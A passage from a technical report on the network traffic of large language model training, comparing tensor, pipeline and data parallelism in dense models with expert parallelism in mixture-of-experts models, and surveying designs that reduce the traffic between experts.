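About 90% of the bytes stayed inside the server, where each GPU could send 450 GB/s, compared with 50 GB/s over the network between servers. Inside the server, the tensor-parallel exchanges would take at least half a second per step. Over the network between servers, they would take 4.7 seconds and lengthen the step from 6.2 to about 10.4 seconds. That would cut throughput by 40%, close to the 43% loss in the benchmarks for *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*. All the pipeline-parallel and data-parallel traffic together would take only about half a second over the same network, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

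The bubble wasted more time than that. If each passage was its own micro-batch, a basic schedule would have left the GPUs idle for 15/16 as long as they worked. With 8 groups of layers per chip, idle time fell to about 12% of working time. Meta also adapted the model to the pipeline. It had planned 128 layers, 8 for each of the 16 stages, but removed one from each end to balance memory and workload.

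Comparing two of Meta's configurations supports the bubble formula. On 8,192 GPUs, each replica had 32 passages per step, and each GPU averaged 430 trillion FLOPs per second. Doubling the number of GPUs while keeping the total batch the same left each replica with 16 passages. This raised the calculated bubble from 6% to 12%, which should have reduced throughput per GPU by about 5%. The measured drop was 7%.

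In the last phase of training, Meta lengthened the passages to 131,072 tokens, so a batch of the same size held only 128 of them. To keep all the GPUs busy, Meta added *context parallelism*, which divides a single passage among groups of chips. The attention blocks need information from the whole passage, so the chips gather that information once per layer. Throughput fell to 380 trillion FLOPs per second.

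Llama's layout is typical of large dense models. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a program that models AI infrastructure, searched for the best configuration under Meta's constraints and arrived at the same tensor and pipeline settings. Nemotron-4 340B combined 8-way tensor parallelism with 12 pipeline stages and reached 405 trillion FLOPs per second on 6,144 GPUs, according to Narayanan's slides. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculated the traffic for a series of dense models with up to a trillion parameters. More than 75% of it came from tensor parallelism and stayed inside a server, and over 99% of GPU pairs exchanged nothing. For the trillion-parameter model, the calculated traffic between GPU pairs was about 300 GB inside a server and 6 GB outside.

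### Why wider models are easier to network

A transformer layer of the standard shape has about 12h² parameters. Llama 3.1 405B fits this almost exactly, with 3.2 billion per layer. Training therefore takes 6 × 12h², or 72h², FLOPs per token in each layer, and each of t chips does an equal share of this. For the same token and layer, tensor parallelism requires each chip to send 8h(t − 1)/t numbers. Dividing one by the other gives

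FLOPs per number sent = 9h / (t − 1)

Computation grows with the square of the model's width, while communication grows in proportion to the width, so doubling the width doubles the work each chip does per number sent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 21,000 FLOPs per number, or 10,500 per byte, which again comes to 38 GB/s at 400 trillion FLOPs per second. A model as wide as Llama 3 8B, which has vectors of 4,096 numbers, would need about 150 GB/s to keep the same eight chips computing at the same speed.

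With tensor parallelism, adding layers doesn't increase the computation done per number sent, because each layer adds exchanges as well as computation. Splitting each layer across more chips reduces this ratio, and going from 8 chips to 16 cuts it by more than half.

*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls this relationship the square-cube law, after the geometric rule that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers to send. The paper tests the idea on pipeline parallelism, using V100 GPUs with connections of 500 megabits per second, a tiny fraction of the speed of Meta's links. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of those in BERT-base, a small model from 2018, 32% with vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 82% with GPT-3's vectors of 12,288. Even with a round-trip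 delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, the GPT-3-sized layers kept the GPUs busy 60% of the time.

The trend is convincing, but the percentages don't apply to current hardware. An H100 has roughly eight times the peak speed of a V100, so it would need a correspondingly faster connection to stay as busy. The result also covers only pipeline transfers. The developers estimated that splitting individual layers over such a connection would be practical only above a width of about 65,000, four times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

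Making a model wider doesn't improve the ratio of computation to communication in data parallelism, because the gradient grows as fast as the computation. If each replica processes T tokens per step, each parameter takes part in 6T FLOPs and adds about 2 numbers to the gradient exchange. The ratio is therefore about 3T FLOPs per number sent, whatever the size of the model, and it improves only when each replica processes more tokens per step.

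On real clusters, larger dense models have trained at least as efficiently as smaller ones. When Narayanan and colleagues scaled from a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 32 GPUs to one with a trillion on 3,072, the share of peak speed achieved rose from 44% to 52%. Width doesn't explain all of this gain, because bigger matrices also run more efficiently on each GPU. The largest models also used more tensor and pipeline parallelism, which would have reduced the gain.

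### Fast links for a few chips, slower links for the rest

A large dense model needs very fast links among a small group of chips, usually the eight in one server, but tolerates much slower links beyond them. Meta designed its cluster accordingly, with full bandwidth within pods of 3,072 GPUs but only a seventh of that between pods. The Llama run needed at least six pods and still reached 41% of peak speed. According to Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), the company's scheduler keeps a very large job's tensor-parallel traffic within a rack and its pipeline traffic within a zone, and lets only data-parallel traffic cross between buildings. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a similar arrangement as general practice among companies training the largest models.

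Wang and colleagues propose removing the top layer of switches, which dense models hardly use. They calculate that this would reduce the cost of the network by 38% to 77% without slowing the training of dense models.

The slower links still have to be fast by everyday standards. Llama's pipeline and data traffic averaged 4.4 GB/s per chip, about 70 times the capacity of the connections in the SWARM experiment, and all 16,384 chips needed this at once. Peak demand is higher than this average because much of the gradient traffic comes in bursts. Chu and colleagues found that at larger scales these bursts congested the network and slowed the pipeline transfers.

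The margin also shrinks when developers add chips to finish a run sooner. If they keep the same batch and add replicas, each replica gets fewer tokens but still exchanges a gradient of the same size. With twice as many replicas, Llama's chips would have half as much time to send the same 18.8 GB, and the pipeline bubble would double.

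## What mixture-of-experts models send between chips

Engineers can divide an MoE model into pipeline stages and replicas just as they divide a dense one. Unlike a dense model, it also needs all-to-alls to send tokens to their experts and back. The chips involved are often in several servers, so much of the data has to cross the slower scale-out network.

### One token's path through a layer

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, and its router picks 8 of them for each token. Suppose 64 GPUs share these experts, four to each, and a token's vector starts on GPU 1. NVIDIA divides what happens next into four stages:

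1. **Route.** GPU 1 scores all 256 experts for the token and picks the top 8.
2. **Dispatch.** GPU 1 groups its tokens by destination, and an all-to-all delivers a copy of the vector to each chosen expert. The receiving GPUs regroup the arrivals by expert, so that each expert can process its tokens together.
3. **Compute.** Each chosen expert runs its feed-forward network on the vector.
4. **Combine.** A second all-to-all returns the eight results to GPU 1, which adds them up using the router's weights and puts the token back in its original position.

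In the backward pass, GPU 1 sends the gradient of the layer's output to the same eight experts. Each expert computes the gradients of its own weights and of its input, then returns the input gradient to GPU 1, which adds up the eight contributions. Each layer therefore needs four all-to-alls per micro-batch, and DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers need 232.

The volume of each exchange is roughly

numbers sent per chip in one all-to-all = T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP

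where

- T is the number of tokens that start on the chip (in the dense formulas, T counted the tokens of a whole replica)
- K is the number of experts the router picks for each token
- h is the length of a token's vector
- EP is the number of chips that share one set of experts

The last factor leaves out copies whose expert is on the same chip, assuming the router spreads tokens evenly. Sharing the experts among 64 chips instead of 8 increases the volume by only an eighth. With eight GPUs per server, however, the share of copies that have to leave the server rises from zero to seven-eighths. The total number of experts doesn't appear in the formula, so developers can add experts without increasing the traffic per chip, as long as K stays the same.

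The size of each expert determines how much computation accompanies this traffic. An expert with three matrices and an inner width of w has 3hw parameters, so it performs 18hw FLOPs per token over the forward and backward passes. For each token it processes, the chips send 4h numbers, one vector in each of the four exchanges. Dividing one by the other gives

expert FLOPs per number sent = 4.5w

Making the whole model wider therefore doesn't increase the computation per number sent, although it does with tensor parallelism in a dense model. Only wider experts increase it, but developers have moved towards many small experts because they give better quality for the same compute. Qwen3.8's experts have an inner width of 2,048, which gives about 9,200 FLOPs per number sent, compared with about 21,000 for tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B. The attention blocks add some computation, but they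 share the chips' time with the experts.

### Why experts need their own form of parallelism

The older ways of dividing a model suit experts badly when engineers use them alone.

Tensor parallelism would split each expert's matrices, which are already small. If eight chips shared one of Qwen3.8's experts, each would get a slice only 256 numbers wide, too narrow for a GPU to multiply efficiently.

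With pipeline parallelism alone, a large MoE model would need too many stages. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has about 11 billion parameters, whose training state takes up about 180 GB, or nine-tenths of a B200's memory, before counting activations. The pipeline would therefore need around 60 stages, and the chips would have to process hundreds of micro-batches per step to keep the bubble small.

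Plain data parallelism can't be used because the model doesn't fit on one chip. With sharded data parallelism, the weights that the chips have to gather grow with the total parameters, while the useful computation grows only with the active ones. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured the effect at the Allen Institute for AI on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They added experts to a small test model while keeping its active size nearly fixed. Their older software, which relied on sharding, slowed down as the model grew, while their new software, which uses expert parallelism, kept most of its speed. The two versions differ in several other ways, so the result can't be attributed to expert parallelism alone.

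In a narrower test, the same team trained a model with 32 experts per layer, first with every expert on every GPU and then with the experts divided among the eight GPUs (expert parallelism). Speed was almost identical, at 53,512 and 54,063 tokens per second per GPU, while peak memory fell from 129 to 78 GiB. Expert parallelism added exchanges at every layer, but each GPU had an eighth as many expert gradients to synchronise. That may be why training didn't slow down, although one run of each setup isn't enough to establish the cause.

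Sharding moves weights between chips, while expert parallelism moves tokens. In Wojdyla's example, 64 GPUs process 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 65,536 tokens per GPU. The 535-billion-parameter model sends each token to eight experts as a vector of 3,072 numbers, half its normal width. By the formula, each GPU sends 3.2 GB per all-to-all, and 6.3 GB per layer in the forward pass. If the experts hold about 97% of the parameters, as in the smaller version of the model, each GPU would receive about 1 TB per forward pass if it gathered their weights instead. Moving tokens therefore takes less traffic unless the model has more than about 160 layers, and even Llama 3.1 405B has only 126. The advantage would be greater with a smaller batch, which would reduce only the token traffic.

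### DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers, so eight copies contain 57,344. Four exchanges in each of 58 layers bring the total to 13.3 million numbers per token per training step. That is about 27 MB at two bytes per number, or about 20 MB if the chips use one byte per number on the way to the experts and two on the way back.

DeepSeek processed 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 GPUs in under two months, or at least 1,400 tokens per second per GPU. At 20 MB per token, each GPU would have to send nearly 30 GB per second throughout the run, before any measures to reduce the traffic. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second can send 50 GB per second. If the experts are spread over eight servers, seven-eighths of the traffic goes through that card and takes up about half its capacity.

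Llama 3.1 405B's tensor parallelism produced a similar load, 38 GB per second per GPU. The two models also do almost the same amount of computation for each byte they send, about 11,000 FLOPs for DeepSeek-V3 and 10,500 for Llama. But Llama's traffic stayed among eight GPUs in one server, where each could send 450 GB per second, while DeepSeek-V3's would have to reach 64 GPUs, mostly over links a ninth as fast.

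Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MFABRIC*, found a similar pattern when they measured the traffic of three smaller MoE models. In Mixtral 8×7B, tensor parallelism accounted for over 60% of the bytes and expert parallelism for about 30%. The other two models didn't use tensor parallelism, and expert parallelism accounted for more than 80% of their traffic.

The formula can be checked against a benchmark in which NVIDIA timed a single dispatch on H100s, with 4,096 tokens per GPU and DeepSeek-V3's vector length and number of experts. The calculated times below assume eight experts per token, two bytes per number, and links running at full speed (450 GB/s inside a server and 50 GB/s between servers).

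| GPUs sharing the experts | Share of copies leaving the server | Calculated time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 16 | 1/2 | 4.7 ms | 5.8 ms |
| 32 | 3/4 | 7.0 ms | 8.1 ms |
| 64 | 7/8 | 8.2 ms | 9.2 ms |

The measured times are 11% to 39% longer than the calculated ones, which is reasonable because links never quite reach their rated speed. Going from 8 to 16 GPUs more than quadruples the time, because half the copies now leave the server, but going from 16 to 64 adds much less time.

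### How much training time the exchanges take

In the setups NVIDIA describes, all-to-alls typically take up 20% to 60% of training time before optimisation. The highest figures, 40% to 60%, are for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, with its experts divided among 64 GPUs in different servers. The lowest, around 20%, is for experts divided among 64 GPUs inside a single NVL72 rack.

Researchers outside NVIDIA report similar shares. In *FAST*, a 2026 paper on a system for scheduling all-to-alls, Lei, Lee and colleagues give a range of 30% to 56% for models such as DeepSeek's and Mixtral. They cite this range as background, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement with a known setup. Liao and colleagues measured 21% to 33% for Mixtral 8×7B on a production cluster of 128 GPUs with 400-gigabit network cards. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them, so a lower share than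 DeepSeek-V3's is plausible.

Some of this time goes into sorting tokens, and faster links wouldn't shorten that part. Tao and colleagues traced one MoE layer's forward pass inside an eight-GPU server. Dispatch and combine took 5.9 milliseconds, while the experts' computation took 3.6. The two all-to-alls accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 milliseconds, and the GPUs spent the rest rearranging tokens before and after each transfer. By writing each token directly into its expert's memory, the team reduced the total to 4.7 milliseconds. The two traces came from different servers, so the saving is approximate.

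### Uneven loads and small multiplications

The formula is based on every chip receiving the same number of tokens, but routers rarely distribute them so evenly. An all-to-all finishes only when its slowest transfer finishes, and the next layer can't start until then. If the busiest chip gets 30% more tokens than average, the expert computation takes about 30% longer, and an average chip sits idle for nearly a quarter of that time.

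Engineers can't plan around a fixed traffic pattern either. Lei and colleagues note that the traffic changes every few hundred milliseconds, and that delays get worse when several chips send to the same one at once. Liao and colleagues found that the load on each expert varied widely over 10,000 training steps of Mixtral. The loads evened out as training progressed, because the loss included a penalty for imbalance, but most of the traffic still ran between a few pairs of GPUs.

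Such penalties can also fail through what Tao and colleagues call token gerrymandering, in which the router learns to lower the penalty while the actual imbalance grows. They demonstrated it with a mathematical example and observed it in one training run. NVIDIA's software can instead copy a busy expert to a chip with spare capacity. The chips then have to send the expert's weights to the new location and return its gradients, so copying too many experts would take more time than it saved.

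GPUs also run small experts inefficiently. The GPU has to read an expert's weights from its memory, which takes the same time whether the expert processes ten tokens or a thousand. NVIDIA says each of DeepSeek-V3's experts handles about 128 tokens at a time, while a GPU needs thousands to approach its peak speed. Larger batches would help, but they take more memory and add to the traffic.

The server's CPU can cause further delays because it has to launch every operation the GPU performs. An MoE layer consists of many short operations, and in many implementations the CPU also has to wait for a count of the tokens each expert has received. *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes the AI company Nous Research's efforts to speed up MoE training. Two token-handling operations took up about 53% of the step time, and most of that was CPU overhead. When the engineers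 temporarily removed one line of code that caused some of this overhead, throughput rose by 30%.

### Is communication a fundamental limit?

NVIDIA describes MoE training as "fundamentally communication-bound", except in systems whose parallelism accounts for the mismatch between parameters and computation. The company sells networking equipment as well as GPUs, so it benefits if customers believe that MoE models need exceptionally fast networks. Its own results suggest that the exception is broad. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, better transfer software reduced the share of time lost to all-to-alls from 40–60% to 30–40%, and overlapping the transfers with computation then reduced it to under 5%.

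Overlapping communication with computation is difficult because an expert can't start until its tokens arrive, and the next layer can't start until the results return. A chip working on only one micro-batch has little to compute while it waits. NVIDIA's schedule, which is similar to one DeepSeek used earlier, pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips can compute for one while sending data for the other.

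By a rough calculation, computation on H100s can take longer than communication, so a good schedule can hide most of the traffic. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 12,700 FLOPs for every byte that leaves the server, assuming 20 MB of traffic per token. A link that sends 50 GB per second could therefore be fast enough for a GPU computing at about 635 trillion FLOPs per second. Meta's H100s averaged 400 trillion when training Llama 3.1 405B.

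Faster chips need faster links to keep this balance. At the 1,048 trillion FLOPs per second that NVIDIA's GB200 systems reached, each GPU would need to send about 82 GB/s between servers, more than a 50 GB/s link can carry. Whether communication limits MoE training therefore depends on the ratio of chip speed to network speed, the model and the software.

Overlapping transfers with computation slows the computation, because the transfers use some of the GPU's processing units. NVIDIA found that this made matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient for DeepSeek-V3. Tao and colleagues measured a slowdown of 23% to 27% when they ran expert computation and a transfer at the same time, but the two still finished 22% to 25% sooner than when run one after the other. However, when they split an entire layer's work into four overlapping parts, the forward pass took 6% longer than without overlap,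 and they decided against this kind of overlap in their training software.

Even so, that software trained models with 13 billion to 1.2 trillion total parameters at 34% to 40% MFU, close to the 41% that Meta achieved with a dense model. The larger models kept each set of experts within one eight-GPU server and used pipeline parallelism between servers. The figures are somewhat inflated because the team assigned tokens to experts at random, which balances the load better than a real router does. The team also calculated the largest model's MFU against the GPU's 16-bit peak, which is lower than the peak for the 8-bit arithmetic the model used.

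Other engineers have traced slowdowns that looked like network limits to software. When Nous Research increased the number of GPUs sharing the experts from two to four, throughput fell by 30%, even though all four were in one server. The cause was a setting that gave the transfer software too few of the GPU's processing units. With 128 units instead of 24, dispatch ran 2.3 times as fast. The company later scaled a 30-billion-parameter model from 8 to 128 GPUs, keeping each set of experts inside one server, and lost only 6% of its throughput per GPU.

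Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, rewrote the low-level code for its MoE layers and increased training throughput by 41% on several NVL72 racks. Lei and colleagues changed only the order and routes of the transfers. On 32 AMD GPUs with a slow network between servers, MoE training then ran 1.2 to 4.5 times as fast as it did with AMD's standard library.

Fast links don't guarantee high utilisation either. For the 535-billion-parameter run, Wojdyla's team at Open Athena used NVL72 racks, in which each GPU can send 900 GB per second. The run reached 21.5% MFU, about half of Meta's figure for Llama. If the B200's peak is 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second, as it is for the similar B300, each GPU spent about 285 microseconds per token. For a model of this design with 100 layers, the expert traffic would take about 22 microseconds per token at full link speed if it stayed inside the rack, which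 is less than a tenth of that time. Small multiplications, token sorting and padding more likely explain the rest, although the team doesn't give a breakdown.

The padding comes from how Open Athena handled uneven loads. Its software gives every expert a fixed number of slots, and the GPU wastes computation on any that stay empty. When an expert's slots are full, the software drops further assignments to it, and the affected tokens continue with their other experts' results. It dropped 3.4% of assignments during the run. More slots would have reduced that share but required more memory and more computation on empty slots.

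## Designs that reduce expert traffic

Much of the traffic between experts comes from choices that engineers can change. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (Sun and Waleffe, 2026) describes the volume of traffic per training step as roughly the product of five quantities: the number of MoE layers, the tokens in the batch, the experts chosen per token, the length of the vectors and the bytes per number. Engineers can lower most of these, usually at some risk to quality. They can also leave the model unchanged and send fewer duplicate vectors, or keep the chips computing during transfers.

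### One copy per server

Standard transfer software sends a separate copy of a token's vector to each chosen expert, even when several of them are in the same server. In *two-stage dispatch*, a GPU sends one copy over the slower network to each server that holds chosen experts, and that server passes it on over its fast internal links. The software can also add up several experts' results before returning them. The model loses no quality because the layer would have added them anyway.

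DeepSeek's DeepEP and NVIDIA's HybridEP are libraries that work this way. NVIDIA also timed HybridEP in its H100 dispatch benchmark. The table compares those times with the times for a standard all-to-all. It also gives the expected number of copies of a token that leave its server, assuming eight evenly chosen experts per token.

| GPUs sharing the experts | Copies leaving, one per expert | Copies leaving, one per server | Standard dispatch | HybridEP dispatch |
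|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.0 | 5.8 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 32 | 6 | 2.7 | 8.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| 64 | 7 | 4.6 | 9.2 ms | 4.6 ms |

With 16 GPUs, HybridEP cut the time almost to the quarter expected from removing duplicates. The saving from removing duplicates shrinks as the experts spread over more servers, because fewer of a token's experts are on the same server. With 64 GPUs, HybridEP still halved the time, which is more than removing duplicates would explain, so it probably also uses the links better.

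China Telecom and Huawei use a coarser version, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*. Each server gathers all the tokens from the other servers in its group, discards those its experts don't need, and distributes the rest among its own chips. With 16 chips sharing the experts, training throughput was about 15% higher than with a single all-to-all across the group. If each server holds eight chips, the group spans two servers, and gathering everything wastes little because nearly every token needs an expert in both. But across eight servers, this method would send seven copies of each token, the same number as the standard method. The team has used these techniques to train models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters on as many as 8,192 Huawei chips.

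DeepSeek also restricted the router. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and sent each token to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts would be on 5.3 different servers on average. Sending one copy per server, rather than one per expert, reduces the average number of copies that leave a token's own server from 7 to 4.6. The limit reduces it further, to at most about 3.5, so the two measures together halve the traffic.

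The disadvantage is that the router can't always choose the eight experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 performed well despite this, which suggests that the loss is small, but only a controlled comparison could measure it. DeepSeek also calculated that the links inside each server could deliver a token to 3.2 experts on average without causing delays, so a token could use up to 13 experts across four servers, instead of eight, without communication taking longer.

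In *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining*, Gulhane, Anthony and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, reduced the number of copies without restricting the router. They noticed that routers often choose the same experts together. In one layer of a model that used two experts per token, the router sent 42% of tokens to one of 64 pairs of experts, out of 8,128 possible. The researchers put experts that were often chosen together on the same GPU and sent each GPU at most one copy of each token. With six experts per token and 32 GPUs, this removed 35% of the copies, compared with 6% when the experts were placed in numerical order.

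In some layouts, the Zyphra team also moved tokens in advance to the GPUs where their next experts were likely to be. All-to-all communication ran 1.16 to 2.63 times as fast as with NVIDIA's standard dispatcher, and whole training steps ran up to 1.41 times as fast. The test model had only 12 layers and, judging by its dimensions, at most about 20 billion parameters.

### Smaller numbers and hidden transfers

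Sending vectors to the experts at one byte per number and returning the results at two, rather than using two bytes both ways, cuts traffic by a quarter but adds some rounding error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this combination and uses it to calculate when computation can completely hide the transfers. For one token and one expert, the forward pass takes 6hw FLOPs and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the vector's length and w is the expert's inner width. The ratio is 2w FLOPs per byte, or about 6,100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A chip therefore needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion FLOPs per second it computes to hide the transfers completely.

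NVIDIA's pairing of forward and backward passes keeps the chips computing during most transfers. Engineers can overlap more of the traffic with computation by splitting an expert's backward pass in two. The chip first computes the gradient of the expert's input, which another chip needs. It then computes the gradients of the expert's own weights while the first result is being sent. The first forward pass and the last backward pass of a step have no pass to pair with, so their transfers still cause delays.

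Overlapping transfers with computation doesn't reduce the number of bytes sent, so it helps little when the link is very slow. If transfers take ten times as long as computation, even perfect overlap shortens the total time by only 9%. By DeepSeek's rule, a link that gave each chip 1 GB/s could keep up only with an H100 running at less than 1% of its peak speed.

### Separate layouts for attention and experts

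Engineers often split a long passage across several GPUs for the attention blocks, but an expert processes each token separately and gains nothing from the split. Older software could divide a set of experts only among GPUs that worked on different data. Splitting each passage eight ways and the experts eight ways therefore took at least 64 GPUs, and the all-to-all exchanges often had to run between servers.

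NVIDIA engineers introduced *Parallel Folding*, which lets the same eight GPUs divide up a passage in the attention blocks and then the experts in the MoE layer. Only the pipeline stages have to match between the two. More of the data then stays on the fast links inside a server, even if the total volume is unchanged.

In *MoE Parallel Folding*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared folding with the best configuration they could find without it in the same software. On 128 H100s, MFU rose from 46.3% to 49.3% for Mixtral 8×22B, a model with about 140 billion parameters. For a variant with 64 small experts instead of 8 large ones, it rose from 17.1% to 28.8%. For the largest model they tested, a version of Llama 3-70B with eight experts per layer and about 460 billion parameters, it rose from 38.8% to 41.6%. The runs dropped any tokens beyond an expert's equal share, so uneven loads didn't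 slow them as they would in many real runs.

The model with small experts gained the most from folding, but it still reached less than 60% of the original Mixtral's efficiency. The size and number of experts, which designers choose, affected efficiency more here than the layout did.

### Fewer layers with experts

Sun and Waleffe of NVIDIA reduced the number of MoE layers. Their baseline resembles the company's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 6 attention blocks, 23 MoE blocks and 23 Mamba-2 blocks. Like attention blocks, Mamba-2 blocks pass information between tokens, but they update a running summary instead of comparing tokens directly.

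The redesigned model, CE-MoE (for "communication-efficient"), has only 8 MoE blocks. Eight dense feed-forward blocks and seven additional Mamba-2 blocks replace the others. Each remaining MoE block has 192 experts instead of 128, and the experts are nearly twice as wide, which keeps the total and active parameter counts almost unchanged. Each token goes to 7 experts in each of the 8 MoE blocks, or 56 in all, compared with 138 in the baseline. This cuts expert traffic by 59%, and the wider experts do nearly twice as much computation for each vector they receive.

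CE-MoE, with 31.5 billion total and 3.5 billion active parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens in 33.3% fewer H100 GPU-hours than the baseline. It averaged 58.65 on 11 benchmarks, against 58.37 for the baseline. The savings were similar at four smaller sizes. In a longer comparison, CE-MoE trained on 1.25 trillion tokens in 21% fewer GPU-hours than the baseline took for 1 trillion, and again scored slightly higher.

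The comparisons are careful, but the model has only roughly 33 billion parameters, and the 300-billion-token run used about one five-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The baseline also used 16-bit numbers and a standard all-to-all. Sun and Waleffe warn that the savings could change with lower precision, larger clusters or overlapping communication with computation. If overlap already hid most of the expert traffic, removing that traffic would save less time.

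CE-MoE may not suit every architecture. In a small test, models with seven attention blocks in a row became unstable and eventually failed to train, while models with seven Mamba-2 blocks trained smoothly. CE-MoE also had more uneven expert loads than the baseline. It was more prone to sudden jumps in the loss early in training when the batch didn't grow with the number of experts.

### Shorter vectors and fixed destinations

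Another approach, LatentMoE, compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts. Sun and Waleffe's version shortened the vectors from 2,688 numbers to 672 but used 22 experts per token instead of 6, so the model still sent 92% as many numbers per token in each exchange. The designers used nearly all of the saving to improve quality, and the benchmark average rose by 2.4 points.

Cui, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel*, made the traffic independent of the number of chosen experts. Their test models had vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each MoE layer transforms the vector and cuts it into eight pieces of 128, and every piece has its own router and its own set of experts. With *Head Parallel*, each GPU handles the same piece, or pieces, of every token:

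1. An all-to-all sends each piece to its assigned GPU before any routing takes place.
2. That GPU chooses the experts for the piece and runs them locally.
3. A second all-to-all returns the results, and the layer combines them into a full vector.

With Head Parallel, GPUs send each vector only once, however many experts process its pieces. With four experts per token, this creates a quarter of the traffic of expert parallelism. Every GPU also receives the same amount of data, even if the routers select a few experts more often than others. However, each expert processes only one piece of the vector, and Head Parallel alone can't use more GPUs than there are pieces. Cui and colleagues suggest using Head Parallel between servers and expert parallelism within them.

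On H100s with fast NVLink connections, a model using this design, with 4.2 billion total and 0.2 billion active parameters, took 34.4 hours to train on 10 billion tokens. A standard MoE model with expert parallelism took 55.3 hours. This design was therefore 1.61 times as fast, with almost identical average accuracy (45.2% against 45.3%). With 2.2 billion total parameters, it was only about 1.1 times as fast.

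Adding experts doesn't change the traffic in either method, so the reduction in traffic can't explain why the larger model had a much greater speed-up. Cui and colleagues attribute part of the speed-up to code that runs large numbers of small experts more efficiently. Reducing traffic might help more on a slower network, but the larger test model was about 240 times smaller than a trillion-parameter one.

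### Could the experts be at different sites?

*HybridEP* (Xia, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a system for sharing experts between data centres, unrelated to NVIDIA's library of the same name. Xia, Li and Wang argue that overlapping communication with computation has little benefit when bandwidth is low, so their system sends some experts' weights to the tokens instead of sending every token to its experts. When bandwidth was limited, it ran up to 5.6 times as fast as other MoE training systems. Those systems were slowed by the same links, so the result doesn't show that such training can match a single cluster.

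*Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce traffic when running a finished model, which relies on a token's vectors being similar from one layer to the next. The chips keep a vector from an earlier layer and send only a compressed version of the change since then. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, this cut traffic between servers by 58% but lowered the average benchmark score by 3.8 points. Throughput over slow Ethernet connections was up to 2.38 times as high. Pre-training a model this way would also require compressing the gradients that pass between experts, which the team didn't test.

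A rough calculation for DeepSeek-V3 shows how much training traffic would remain if two sites each held half the experts and the software sent only one copy of a token between them. Nearly every token would need an expert at the other site, so one vector per token would cross in each exchange. That comes to 2.5 MB per token, down from 20 MB for all eight copies. With 60 million tokens per step, each site would send about 75 TB per step. At one step every 19 seconds, the link would have to carry about 32 terabits per second in each direction. That is the capacity of 80 400-gigabit network cards, each of which usually serves one GPU.

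If each site instead held a complete replica, the sites would need to exchange only gradients. At two bytes per number, each site would send about 1.3 TB per step, less than a fiftieth of the expert traffic. Using experts in only a third of the layers, as CE-MoE does, would reduce the expert traffic to about 26 TB. Head Parallel could halve that to about 13 TB, because only half of each vector would have to travel between sites. Even if both methods worked at this scale, the expert traffic would be about ten times the gradient traffic.

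With a batch of only 4 million tokens, the comparison could reverse, because the gradient exchange doesn't shrink with the batch. But DeepSeek-V3's layers would still need 232 all-to-alls per micro-batch, each subject to the delay between sites, while replicas combine their gradients once per step, or less often with some methods.

Engineers would have a strong reason to split experts between sites only if no single site could hold a full replica of the model. One replica of the EUROPA consortium's 952-billion-parameter model took 384 GPUs, less than a fortieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

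## What a tightly networked data centre provides

The table compares the three network tiers of a large training operation with a chip's memory and the ordinary internet. The last column gives the time one chip would need to send 0.47 GB. A GPU sends this much to the experts in one DeepSeek-V3 layer if it holds 4,096 tokens, sends each to eight experts and uses two bytes per number.

| Tier (example) | Chips joined | Speed per chip, one direction | Delay | Time to send 0.47 GB |
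|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip (GB300) | 1 | 8,000 GB/s | under 1 µs | 0.06 ms |
| Scale-up domain (GB300 NVL72) | 72 | 900 GB/s | 0.1–0.25 µs | 0.5 ms |
| Scale-out network (GB300) | over 100,000 | 100 GB/s | 2–10 µs | 4.7 ms |
| Inter-site link (Meta) | all chips in two regions | 20–60 GB/s | 5 µs per km | 8–24 ms |
| Ordinary internet (500 Mb/s) | any | 0.06 GB/s | about 50 ms between continents | 7.5 s |

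The two network speeds for the GB300, a recent NVIDIA system, come from NVIDIA, which quotes 1.8 TB/s inside the rack (both directions combined) and 800 gigabits per second beyond it. The delays inside a site are typical ranges from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025). The inter-site speed is the 16 to 48 petabits per second that Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives for a pair of regions, divided among 100,000 chips. The inter-site delay is the time light takes to travel through the fibre.

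Networks don't always reach their rated speeds. NVIDIA says in *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* that its own Ethernet equipment achieves 95% of rated throughput on very large systems, while standard Ethernet achieves about 60% because streams of data collide.

### Why the fastest tier is small

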